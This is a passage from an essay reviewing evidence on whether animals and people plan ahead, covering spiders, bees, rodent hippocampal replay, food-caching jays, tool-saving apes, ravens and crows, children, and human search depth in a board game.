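Louise Barrett's *Beyond the Brain* (2011) proposes that *Portia* solves the detour task with simple rules. For example, a spider on the tower could trace a walkway with its eyes, starting from the prey, and begin again whenever it came to a gap. Its gaze would end at the near end of an unbroken route, and the spider would then only have to remember where to walk. Cross and Jackson reject explanations of this kind because *Portia* seems to plan in other situations. When experimenters hid the prey behind a shutter for 90 seconds and replaced it with a different species, fewer spiders attacked. This is good evidence that *Portia* remembers the prey it has seen, but it doesn't show that the spider compares routes in its head.

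A spider using the tracing rule would still be searching for a route, by looking at the real walkways. *Portia* therefore does at least part of what planning requires, since it chooses a route before taking the first step. Whether it also uses a world model is uncertain.

### Bumblebees and a ball

*Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes a study that Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published in *Science* in June 2026. They put bumblebees in an arena too low to fly in, with an artificial flower on the ceiling just out of reach. The bees had already learned that the flower held sugar, and they had pushed a foam ball off a flower on the floor. Nobody had shown them that they could stand on the ball, yet 75% of them rolled it under the ceiling flower and climbed up.

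However, bumblebees like rolling balls, and Loukola himself told NPR in *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that the first experiment might show only play. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* describes a further test that makes this less likely. Researchers showed the bees a flower above one of two compartments, then hid it. Of 30 bees, 23 rolled the ball into the correct compartment. Guessing would produce a result that good about once in 400 tries. But a bee would also succeed if it simply walked back to where it remembered the flower, rolling a ball as it went.

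The 2025 review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* found no convincing evidence that insects build internal models of cause and effect. The bee study seriously challenges that conclusion but doesn't yet overturn it.

### Does planning need a large brain?

If the jumping spider *Portia* plans its detours, then an animal with a tiny brain can plan. Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, but Cross and colleagues cite estimates in the tens of thousands for much larger spiders, compared with about 85 billion for humans.

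*Portia*'s plans are very simple, though. With two unbranched routes, both in plain view, a full search examines just two possibilities. The experiments don't show that *Portia* can look several decisions ahead or set itself subgoals. A larger brain may be necessary for that, or for planning about many different things.

*Portia* does show some flexibility outside hunting. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which spiders could try to escape a small island by leaping or swimming, and the experimenters had decided beforehand which would work. *Portia* usually repeated a method that had succeeded and switched after one that had failed. Five related species that lure prey by trying different signals on the prey's web also solved the problem, while two that don't hunt this way showed no sign of solving it. This kind of trial and error doesn't require planning, but the result suggests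 that an ability can evolve for one purpose and then spread to others. Cross and colleagues therefore treat specialised and general problem-solving as two ends of a continuum.

Ruthenis could accept all this and reply that *Portia* plans only with the kinds of model that evolution gave it, whereas a person can plan with any model. He could then keep his threshold, but it would have to depend on the range of things an animal can plan about rather than on whether it plans at all.

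## Rats and mice that look a few steps ahead

The evidence for a world model is much better in rats than in the spider *Portia*, partly because psychologists can test whether a rat knows what its actions will lead to.

### Telling a habit from a choice

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome devaluation test around 1980. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then pair the food with a poison, so that the rat stops liking the food. Finally, they give the rat the lever again, without any food coming out, and count how often it presses.

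If food arrived during the test, the rat could learn from fresh experience that pressing now brings something bad. Without food, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. A rat that presses less has used its knowledge of the outcome, while one that presses as much as before is acting on a stored value that nothing has yet changed.

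The result usually depends on how long the rat has practised. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that rats respond to the devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. One explanation is that looking ahead is worth the extra time only until practice has made the stored values reliable. Similarly, a driver who follows a familiar route without thinking probably had to work it out at first.

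A gentler version of the test uses fullness instead of poison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test, they had 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or a different one. They drank the same amount both times, so they were equally full, but those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour that the lever delivered.

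Long training doesn't always produce a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that after at least 100 sessions, rats trained to press for alcohol still pressed less if they had drunk some beforehand. Over time, some rats became more sensitive to this devaluation and others less.

The test shows only that the animals look a short way ahead, from pressing a lever to eating. But the same rat can choose by expected outcome in its first weeks and by habit later. If a threshold separates these two mechanisms, rats and mice have already crossed it.

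### Sweeps down the arms of a maze

Neuroscientists look for longer plans by recording from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats and people need for remembering places and events. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one spot. One cell might fire at the entrance to a maze and another halfway down the left arm. With enough cells, researchers can work out where the rat is from the firing alone, although the firing sometimes corresponds to a place where the rat isn't.

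Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that when a rat paused to make a decision at the final junction of a maze, the position decoded from its CA3 neurons swept ahead of it, down one arm and then the other. One of their mazes had four T-junctions in a row, and a rat that took a wrong turn at the last one had to travel more than three metres before it could try again. In the other, a low or high tone indicated which side had food.

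*On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) reports recordings from 237 cells in three rats. Sweeps lasted about 0.15 seconds and occurred about 0.7 times per lap. They were associated with vicarious trial and error, in which a rat at a junction looks one way and then the other. The rat may have been comparing its options during sweeps, but one rat had only about one sweep every five laps and still performed at 93%. Either it made most of its choices without sweeps, or the researchers missed some because they were recording only 33 of its cells.

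Later recordings suggest that such activity is more common than this. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports activity alternating between two upcoming paths at about eight cycles a second. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) reports that how far such sequences reached ahead of the rat varied from moment to moment.

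### Sequences that end at a remembered goal

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013), Pfeiffer and Foster tested four rats in an open arena, two metres square, with 36 small wells. On each trial, a rat had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and then return to a home well for more. The home well changed each day. The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once. While a rat stood still, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path 40 centimetres to two metres long in about a tenth of a second.

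When the rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They also matched the rat's next route more closely than the one it had just taken. This was true even on the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home began from a new place.

But the arena had no obstacles, so the best way home was a straight line. A rat that remembered where home was did not need to search for a route. Pfeiffer and Foster did not know whether rats could also use the sequences to find the best route around barriers.

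### Replay as memory

Neuroscientists call such sequences replay, because many of them repeat journeys the animal has made, but much faster. Replay usually happens while the animal is asleep or pausing, along with bursts of electrical activity called sharp-wave ripples. The sweeps at junctions occur in a different state, during a slower rhythm called theta, at 6 to 12 cycles a second. The main evidence against planning concerns replay, not theta sweeps.

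The review *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes a maze experiment in which replay just before a choice traced the correct path more often than the wrong one. But in such a task, the correct path is also the one that has been rewarded most. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) used a task designed to separate the two. Four rats had to wait at a port in the centre of a maze for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing one of eight arms. Only one arm held a large reward. After that arm had given the reward 4 to 15 times, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again.

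Rats replayed the arm they were about to choose only slightly more often than expected by chance, and not all of them did so. If replay were a plan, that arm should have come up often. The most commonly replayed arm was the previous goal, which no longer held a reward. While the rats were searching, it made up about 20% of the arm replays before a choice, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. The rats stopped favouring that arm in their choices within a few trials, but they went on replaying it through at least two more changes of goal. They also replayed arms they hadn't visited recently more often than arms they had. A statistical model that used the replays to predict whether a rat would choose correctly did little better than chance.

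Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to preserve memories, especially of places that have been rewarding or that the animal hasn't seen for a while. This could explain part of the earlier result, since the rats had been rewarded repeatedly at the home well, and rats in the eight-arm maze replayed the current goal more as they collected more rewards there. It can't easily explain why sequences in the open arena also matched the rats' routes to places other than home.

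Replay could still help with planning indirectly. Loren Frank, one of the researchers on the eight-arm study, thinks replay may update a map of important places (Lyon, 2021). *The hippocampus as a generative model* similarly suggests that replay trains a model for later use. Replay could also train a policy. In a computer simulation by Johnson, agents that practised on replayed routes stopped making errors sooner than agents that didn't, although both groups chose their moves from stored values.

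Other experiments have given mixed results. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* found very few replays at choice points. But *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* reports that replays while rats consume a reward predict their later choices, and *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* finds that sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off differ by destination. Widloski and Foster (2025) found in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* that replay can also happen without ripples, so a search for ripples will miss some of it. That probably doesn't undermine the eight-arm result, because Gillespie and colleagues got the same answer when they looked for replay by another method.

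### A pointer to the goal

The evidence that theta sweeps help rats reach a goal has become stronger. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in the Honeycomb maze, a set of platforms that rise and fall. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them, repeating this until it reaches an unmarked goal. It often has to move sideways or away from the goal, so researchers can separate the direction of the goal from the direction of travel.

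The sweeps pointed towards the goal even when the rat was moving the other way. When the researchers controlled for the rat's distance from the goal, the sweeps pointed towards it more consistently before correct choices than before incorrect ones. But a sweep's direction did not predict which way the rat would move next.

Yu and colleagues see this as planning, but it could also be closer to the desert ant's home vector, since knowing the direction of the goal is often enough to choose the better of two platforms. Sweeps that alternate between two arms of a maze look more like a comparison of possible actions, but even there the recordings don't show that the rat's choice depends on them.

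### Where planning pays

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used simulations to find out when looking ahead helps an animal. A prey animal had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to safety while a predator, on average one and a half times as fast, tried to catch it. Some prey followed habits, repeating complete routes that had worked before. Others made a new plan before each move by imagining 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 future states. With four directions to choose from, even 5,000 states cover every option only about six moves ahead, and safety was at least fourteen moves away.

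The water-like setting was an open grid in which the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Survival rose with visual range, and extra planning improved survival more when the prey could see further. But prey that relied on habit did about as well as prey that planned most deeply. Nearly all the successful prey kept to the edges, which they could do by following a fixed route.

In the land-like setting, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked the view, and Mugan and MacIver varied the number of obstacles. With few or many obstacles, prey that followed habits again survived about as often as prey that planned. With a moderate number, which created patches of cover and open ground, planners survived significantly more often. They hid behind obstacles and dodged in response to the predator. Prey that planned only when entering well-connected areas, and otherwise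 followed habits, survived about as often as those that always planned.

Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land, around 380 million years ago, favoured the evolution of planning because it increased visual range about a hundredfold. *A short natural history of mental time travels* adds that most things a fish can see are already within striking distance, so a fish needs fast reactions more than forethought. Mugan and MacIver point out that jumping spiders, among the few invertebrates for which there is good evidence of planning, have unusually sharp eyes.

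The simulations show that the same planning ability can help a lot in one place and hardly at all in another, but they don't prove this history. Unlike most real animals, the prey had a perfect map and knew the predator's habits. Prey acting on habit also picked a route at the start and kept to it even if the predator was standing in the way. A good policy that reacted to the predator's position might have closed much of the gap with planning.

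### How far ahead a model stays accurate

Mugan and MacIver also limited the prey's vision to one, three or five squares in the patchy settings. Planners then did no better than prey that had long vision but followed habits. The predator was out of sight much of the time, so the planners had to guess where it was, and some of their well-calculated moves took them straight to it.

The same problem limits any planner. Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it gets *d* steps in a row right is

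p^d

If *p* is 0.9, the chance is 53% after six steps and 23% after fourteen. If *p* is 0.99, the chance is 87% after fourteen steps and doesn't fall below half until step 69. Looking much further ahead than that mostly means comparing futures that won't happen, while each extra step multiplies the computation needed. A planner can recover from some errors by planning again after each step, as the simulated prey did, and many errors don't affect which action is best.

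In this simple case, reducing the error per step to a tenth lets the planner look about ten times as far ahead. So if the model improves gradually, useful planning depth also increases gradually. A threshold in results would have to come from the task, as it did with the closed bridge.

### Corballis and Suddendorf

The psychologists Michael Corballis and Thomas Suddendorf had long argued that only humans can relive past events and imagine future ones, an ability called mental time travel. In 2013 Corballis changed his mind, partly because of evidence that rats replay routes in the hippocampus. In people, damage to the hippocampus can take away both the reliving and the imagining. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, a musician who lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He can neither remember his past nor imagine his future,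 though he can still conduct a choir. Replay in rats can also go beyond what they have done. Gillespie and colleagues cite cases in which rats replayed shortcuts they had never taken and places they could see but not reach.

Suddendorf replied the same year that we should expect some continuity between humans and other animals, but that replay in rats did not show that they had the human ability. The eight-arm experiment has since strengthened his position, because it suggests that much replay is unrelated to the next choice. Part of the disagreement may be impossible to settle because, as Davies and Clayton explain, the evidence that people consciously relive events comes from what they say, and rats can't report their experiences.

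Planning doesn't have to be conscious, though, so the more important difference is how far ahead an animal plans. The rats in these experiments wanted food at that moment and had a few metres to go to get it. Providing for a need that hasn't arisen yet is harder, and researchers have looked for this ability in jays, ravens and apes that save food or tools for later.

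## Jays, ravens and apes that save food and tools for later

A person who has just eaten a large dinner can still make sandwiches for the next day. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that other animals can't do anything like this, because only humans act for needs they don't currently have. If that is right, a threshold in mechanism separates humans from every other species. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) explains that planning in this strict sense involves imagining a future in which one's needs or desires have changed. Science News' *Bird Plans* points out that a cat waiting beside a mouse hole is already hunting, so its behavior doesn't qualify.

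### The spoon test

The psychologist Endel Tulving based a test of foresight on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party with chocolate pudding, but she can't eat any because she hasn't brought a spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the spoon test if it picks out an object now that it can use only later, usually somewhere else. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in chimpanzees, had proposed a similar experiment in the 1920s. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) describes his design. One room holds food, another holds the means of getting it, and the ape has access to the rooms at different times.

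Taking the right object doesn't prove foresight. The girl might have become fond of spoons after eating pudding with them, and an animal may pick up a tool because past rewards have made it attractive. If the experimenter rewards correct choices during the test, the animal can also learn the answer from those rewards. Birds that store food in the wild may have an inborn rule that happens to produce the right behaviour. To test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, the experimenter also has to make sure that the animal doesn't want the food when it chooses.

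### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Scrub-jays are members of the crow family that bury food and dig it up later. *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis and Dickinson, 2007) tested whether they would store food for a morning without breakfast. Over six days, each jay spent some mornings in a compartment with breakfast and the others in a compartment where it got nothing for two hours. It could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening, it had its only chance to store food, in one or both compartments. Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* reports that the eight jays put most of their pine nuts in the compartment without breakfast. In a second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts for breakfast and the other food pellets. The jays stored more of each food in the compartment that did not offer it for breakfast.

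The psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News that these were the first results in any animal to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously". But she also suggested a simpler explanation, which *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) calls compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store each food in places where they haven't found it before. This would spread out their supplies, so a thief who found one store wouldn't get everything. A jay with this tendency would pass both tests without thinking about the future.

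Other experiments separated what a jay wanted now from what it would want later. Experimenters fed the bird one food until it was tired of it, then let it store food. Jays still preferred to store whichever food they wouldn't be able to get later, even if they had just eaten too much of it. However, each bird went through several rounds of storing and recovering. Amodio and colleagues explain that a jay might remember, while recovering its food, which earlier choice had turned out well, and repeat that choice in the next round. This can't explain the breakfast experiments, in which the birds stored food only once, but compensatory caching can, so the two explanations together cover all the published results.

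Amodio and colleagues then designed a test in which a planner and a compensatory storer would choose different places. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, with food on every second day. This is what some of the birds experienced:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Food | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

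If the pattern continued, the bird would be in compartment A without food on day 10, so a bird planning for the next day should store the most food there. A bird compensating for past shortages should prefer B, where it had found food only once.

In two experiments, the jays did neither and spread their stores about evenly. One bird in the second experiment put nine items in one compartment and eight in each of the others. The statistical analysis of that experiment's six birds gave a probability of 72% to an even spread, 16% to compensatory caching and about 0.2% to each version of planning the researchers considered.

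This result counts against both explanations, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding. The birds were a different species, and to plan correctly they had to keep track of a three-day cycle and a two-day cycle at once. Wild jays have little reason to do that, since the supply of acorns doesn't change every other day. Amodio and colleagues call for other researchers to repeat both studies.

### Apes with tools and ravens with bottle caps

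Apes and ravens don't depend on stored tools as jays depend on stored nuts, so an inborn habit is less likely to explain why they save them. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tube or a hook to get food from an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose from a set of objects, a quarter of which would work. The ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. When it came back an hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment, it could get the food only if it had brought a suitable tool. The apes chose suitable tools more often than they would have by chance.

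Mulcahy and Call added a control to check whether the apes had just learned that carrying the tool brings food. Apes new to the experiment got food for returning with the right tool, but didn't have to use it. They brought it back on only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the other apes had planned.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results with ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to get food by dropping a stone into a box or giving a bottle cap to a person. They also handled several other objects for five minutes and got no food for it. Later they chose between the stone or cap and three of these useless objects, then waited 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use their choice. In some trials they could instead choose a small piece of dog food to eat at once. The ravens usually took the stone or cap, and almost always did when they could use it immediately.

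### How a stone becomes worth taking

The biologist Johan Lind doubted that either study had ruled out associative learning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both with a program that has no way of representing the future. It stores two kinds of value. The first, v, is the value of doing a particular action when a particular object or place is present, such as taking a stone when it sees one. The second, w, is the learned value of the object or place itself. After each action, the program updates both values according to what comes next:

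Δv = α (u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Food has an inborn value. A box has none, but it gains a learned value if it regularly comes before food, and it can then act as a reward. Animal trainers use this effect when they pair a click with food until a rabbit will work for the click alone.

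Suppose a simulated raven takes a stone, comes to the box and drops the stone in for food worth 6. Lind set α at 0.2 and gave every action a starting value of 1. On the first trial, the food raises the value of dropping the stone from 1 to 2, and the value of the box from 0 to 1.2. The value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8, because the box was still worth 0 when the raven reached it. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so its value begins to rise, just as value spread backwards from the driver's front door to the church. The value of taking the stone reaches about 3.1 after eight trials and nearly 6 after 35.

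The useless objects go the other way. After five attempts without a reward, the value of taking one has dropped from 1 to 0.33. The program chooses partly at random, but it favours actions with higher values. The probability of choosing action B is

Pr(B) = exp(βv_B) / Σ exp(βv)

where the sum covers every available action and β controls how strongly the program favours the best one. Lind set β at 1. After eight trials with the stone, the simulated raven is therefore about 17 times as likely to take it as to take any one useless object. (This example leaves out a small cost that Lind attached to each action.)

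The long delays make almost no difference, because the values are stored in long-term memory. A raven that has learned to value a stone still values it 17 hours later, just as a dog remembers overnight how to give its paw. The raven also doesn't need any special self-control to turn down the dog food, because after enough training the stone's value is higher than the 2 that Lind gave the food.

Lind simulated 500 subjects for each study, using the same settings throughout, and reproduced the main patterns. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. Their performance also dipped and recovered in the same experiments as that of the real ravens. When Lind removed the w values, the program could no longer learn to take the tool, because taking it never brought food directly.

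Real ravens chose the stone more often than simulated ones, possibly because people had raised them and they had handled many objects before. The simulation fit worst for Mulcahy and Call's control, in which the simulated apes brought the tool more often than the real ones. Lind suggests that the real apes may have found the connection between tool and food unclear, and two of the four never tried to solve the problem. Nobody knows what values the animals started with, so the simulation can match patterns better than exact success rates. The simulation shows that these two experiments could have come out as they did without planning, and Lind claims no more than that. He says the model doesn't yet cover birds that store food, because it has no way to represent hunger or fullness.

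Another result is hard to explain by association alone. In 2008 Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck trained chimpanzees extensively to exchange an object for food. When the chimpanzees had to collect the object in advance and wait an hour, they failed, although they succeeded in a similar task with tools. If only an object's value mattered, they should have collected the one that had so often brought them food. Some researchers had taken the failure as a sign that apes have very little foresight.

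Osvath and Persson repeated part of the study with two chimpanzees, two orangutans and a 15-minute delay. When the apes could take only one of four objects, a chimpanzee called Manda chose correctly on 9 of 13 trials and exchanged the object every time. An orangutan called Naong chose correctly on 12 of 13 and exchanged the object on 11. Another orangutan, Dunja, chose correctly on 11 of 14, but then joined Naong, who took the object from her each time. Osvath and Persson admit that the training could explain why the apes chose the object. They think something else must explain why the earlier chimpanzees didn't choose it, perhaps that they had less experience of people as reliable trading partners.

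Monkeys have done worse. Capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed a similar exchange task, and long-tailed macaques saved tools only after extensive training.

### Crows with more than one useful tool

A better test offers several tools that have all brought food before, only one of which will work next time. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team included researchers who had disagreed about earlier studies, and they registered the method in advance.

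The crows first learned to use a stick to get meat from a tube, a stone to open a box and a hook to operate a feeder. Then they learned the sequence of the test using only the tube. A crow saw the tube with food in it for one minute, then moved next door. Five minutes later, it could take one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube. Sometimes the tube held only apple and the five objects included meat, so the best choice was the meat.

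In the test, the crow saw either the box or the feeder. It had never had to wait before using either, and the stick now had the longest history of rewards. A crow that chose by stored value alone should have taken the stick every time. A crow choosing at random would average 2 correct choices out of 10. Three of the four crows scored 9, 7 and 7, and the fourth scored 3. The result held even when the researchers assumed that the crows had ignored the apple and a toy ball and had chosen among only three objects.

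Only four of the nine crows that started training reached the test, so the experiment is better evidence of what some crows can do than of what crows usually do. Crows might also pass the test in a simpler way, by remembering the last apparatus they saw and taking the tool that goes with it, without thinking about going back. To test this, Boeckle and colleagues propose removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that understood what was coming should then take the apple instead of a tool.

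### Three-year-olds and five-year-olds

In *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function*, Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020) gave 87 children a version of the same task, with stickers as rewards. The children saw a sticker inside an apparatus, went elsewhere, chose between a pencil and a paperclip, and later came back to use the tool they had chosen. One delay lasted two minutes and the other five. Both tools had worked equally often before. Each child had two test trials, so guessing would give an average score of 1.

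Three-year-olds averaged 1.10, no better than guessing. Four-year-olds averaged 1.50 and five-year-olds 1.48. The children's scores did not correlate with their results on tests of vocabulary, memory and self-control. The crows' scores look better, but the crows had many more trials to learn the routine.

When four-year-olds pass such tests, they may not always be looking ahead. Miller and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Kirsten Dickerson and others in which children saw a problem and then chose between two valued objects, one of which would solve it. Five- to seven-year-olds chose correctly, but four-year-olds didn't, even though they could remember which problem they had seen, according to Boeckle and colleagues. The four-year-olds would probably have passed an ordinary spoon test, which has one valued object and several worthless ones, for the reason Lind gives.

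The improvement between ages three and five could reflect either a gradual or a sudden change. If each child went suddenly from guessing to understanding, but at different ages, the averages would still rise gradually. Two trials per child are too few to tell which happened.

### Termite nests and long calls

Laboratory tests can't show how animals use foresight in the wild, if they have it. Musgrave and colleagues studied chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo that fish for termites with a thin plant stem. At underground nests, the chimpanzees first have to dig a tunnel with a stronger stick. At nests above ground, they sometimes clear the entrance with a twig.

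The chimpanzees had brought 190 of the 239 fishing stems with them, but only 8 of the 42 strong sticks and none of the 18 twigs. Stems wear out quickly, but chimpanzees have less need to bring the other tools, because they leave strong sticks, which last for weeks, at the nests and can easily find suitable twigs. They never took a strong stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been no use. On seven occasions they arrived at an underground nest with both a stick and a stem.

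These chimpanzees seem to prepare for a particular type of nest and for more than one step. But they may already have wanted termites when they picked the stems, so Musgrave and colleagues claim only that the chimpanzees planned for a current need. The evidence comes mainly from cameras at the nests, which usually didn't record where a chimpanzee had picked its stem or whether it could see the nest from there.

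Male orangutans in Sumatra may choose their travel direction almost a day ahead. Adult males with large cheek pads give calls that carry more than a kilometre, and they face one way throughout the call. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) measured the angle between the direction of a call and the direction the male later travelled. If the two were unrelated, the angle would average 90 degrees. An hour after the first unprompted call of the day, the median was 45 degrees.

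Calls that males gave just before going to sleep still predicted their direction until four o'clock the next afternoon, about 22 hours later. At most hours of that day, the median angle was between 50 and 63 degrees, so the prediction was better than chance but far from exact. Van Schaik and colleagues found that the 18 evening calls that pointed well away from the male's recent direction of travel also predicted where he went the next day, so the males weren't just continuing on the same course. Females that heard an evening call tended to set off towards it in the morning.

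The sample is small, with 41 evening calls, 30 of them from one dominant male. A male could produce this pattern just by remembering a direction or a destination overnight. Desert ants also remember a direction while they do other things. The study doesn't show whether the male had compared several routes, or whether he already wanted whatever he was heading for.

### Preparing for two outcomes

Sometimes a planner can't know which of two things will happen and has to prepare for both. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. A reward dropped in at the top comes out of one of the two openings at the bottom. Anyone who covers only one opening catches it half the time.

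Four-year-olds covered both openings on the first trial and kept doing so. Two-year-olds usually covered only one. Three chimpanzees and five orangutans also covered only one on their first trials, although one chimpanzee later covered both on 34 of 84 trials.

In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 12 elephants. An elephant can cover both openings by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curling the rest under the other. Eight did this at least once, but only one, Nammei, did it regularly. She first covered both openings after 205 trials, and when later tested alone, she did so 46% of the time. She caught the food on 61.5% of those trials, better than chance. Hope and colleagues think she learned by trial and error.

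Failure in this task may have little to do with foresight. When food fell into the curl of Nammei's trunk, she caught it less than half the time, so covering both openings gained her only a few extra pieces of apple. Some primates also find it hard to use both hands at once. Three-year-old children did about as well as four-year-olds after someone had shown them both ways of covering the tube, so the younger children may not have thought of using two hands earlier.

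Chimpanzees have also done better in other versions. In one experiment, a rock fell through a tube onto one of two trays of food, and a chimpanzee could hold the trays steady to avoid losing the food to a person. Chimpanzees held both trays more often when the tube was forked than when it was straight. Critics, including Redshaw and Suddendorf, dispute what this means. Hope and colleagues report unpublished work in which four of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings of a forked tube on the first trial, and three covered both on 18 trials in a row. If those results hold up, at least some chimpanzees have this ability, though most don't show it at first.

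### Needs that haven't arrived

Most of these experiments can't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the animals wanted the food both when they chose a tool and when they used it. The crows, for example, would presumably have eaten the meat at any time during the wait. The jays that stored a food they were tired of come closest to a test, but they may have learned from earlier rounds. A zoo chimpanzee that collected stones and pieces of concrete before opening time, to throw at visitors later, is another possible case. He may well have been calm while he collected them, but he is only one animal, and we don't know what he had already learned about using stones. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show whether other species can plan for a need they don't currently have.

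Other species can probably plan for a need they already have, though less well than humans. Three crows chose the right tool for an apparatus they could no longer see, and chimpanzees bring the right equipment to the right type of nest. But the crows needed long training, and the experiments with apes and birds mostly required a single correct choice followed by a wait. None required an animal to work out a chain of subgoals in advance.

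An experimenter could test both questions at once by repeating the crow study with two changes. Before the crows chose a tool, the experimenter would feed them meat until they wanted no more. The experimenter would also sometimes remove the apparatus while the crows watched.

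## How far ahead people plan

Human adults can plan several steps ahead, but it is hard to measure how many. The two-step task can't measure a planning depth greater than two, and chess is so complicated that psychologists have struggled to predict individual players' moves.

### Four in a row

To avoid both problems, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues chose a game like noughts and crosses, played on a four-by-nine board (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023). Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but an unfinished game can be in any of about 12 million billion positions.

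Because a player's moves don't directly show how far ahead the player looked, the researchers estimated this with a program that searches for good moves. They adjusted the program's settings for each person until its choices matched that person's as often as possible. The program gives each position a quick score by counting useful patterns, such as two neighbouring pieces with space around them. It then tries out moves and replies, always extending the sequence that looks best so far and dropping moves that score badly. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random errors to its scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence it finds, counting both players' moves, so a depth of six means three moves by each player.

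In games between 40 people, the program correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, far more than guessing among the empty squares would. Its searches also partly predicted how long people thought and which squares they looked at, although the researchers had fitted it only to their moves.

The best-fitting depth was usually between four and six moves. When 30 people played for five sessions, their average depth rose from about five to about six. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, depth increased by roughly one move per hundred games. In the five-session experiment, overlooking fewer patterns improved players' ratings at least as much as planning deeper did. In another experiment, people with 20 seconds per move looked slightly further ahead than people with 5 seconds but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

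The increase with practice is more certain than the figure of four to six. That figure is higher than some earlier estimates and doesn't match what players said about their own thinking. The program plans the later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching when this no longer affects its choice. When the researchers let the program stop sooner, the estimated depth fell but still increased with practice. Complete beginners may also plan differently. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts this kind of expert search with a simpler model of how people approach a game they have just learned.

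Psychologists have long debated whether experts are better at recognising patterns or at looking ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023) discuss this question in *Searching for answers*, their response to this study. The two skills may be connected. Stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that knowing these patterns better lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

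These results don't suggest that players acquire a new mental component as they improve. But everyone in the study could already plan, so the results can't show whether there is a threshold at a lower level of planning ability.

### Deciding what not to consider

A full search five moves deep from an empty board would examine 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 sequences, or about 45 million. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the program with typical human settings reaches about the same depth by expanding 636 positions. Even if it scores every legal move from each position, it scores fewer than 23,000 moves.

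This saving is possible because depth depends heavily on how many options a planner takes seriously. If it can afford to examine N sequences and considers b options at each step, it can look ahead

d = log N / log b

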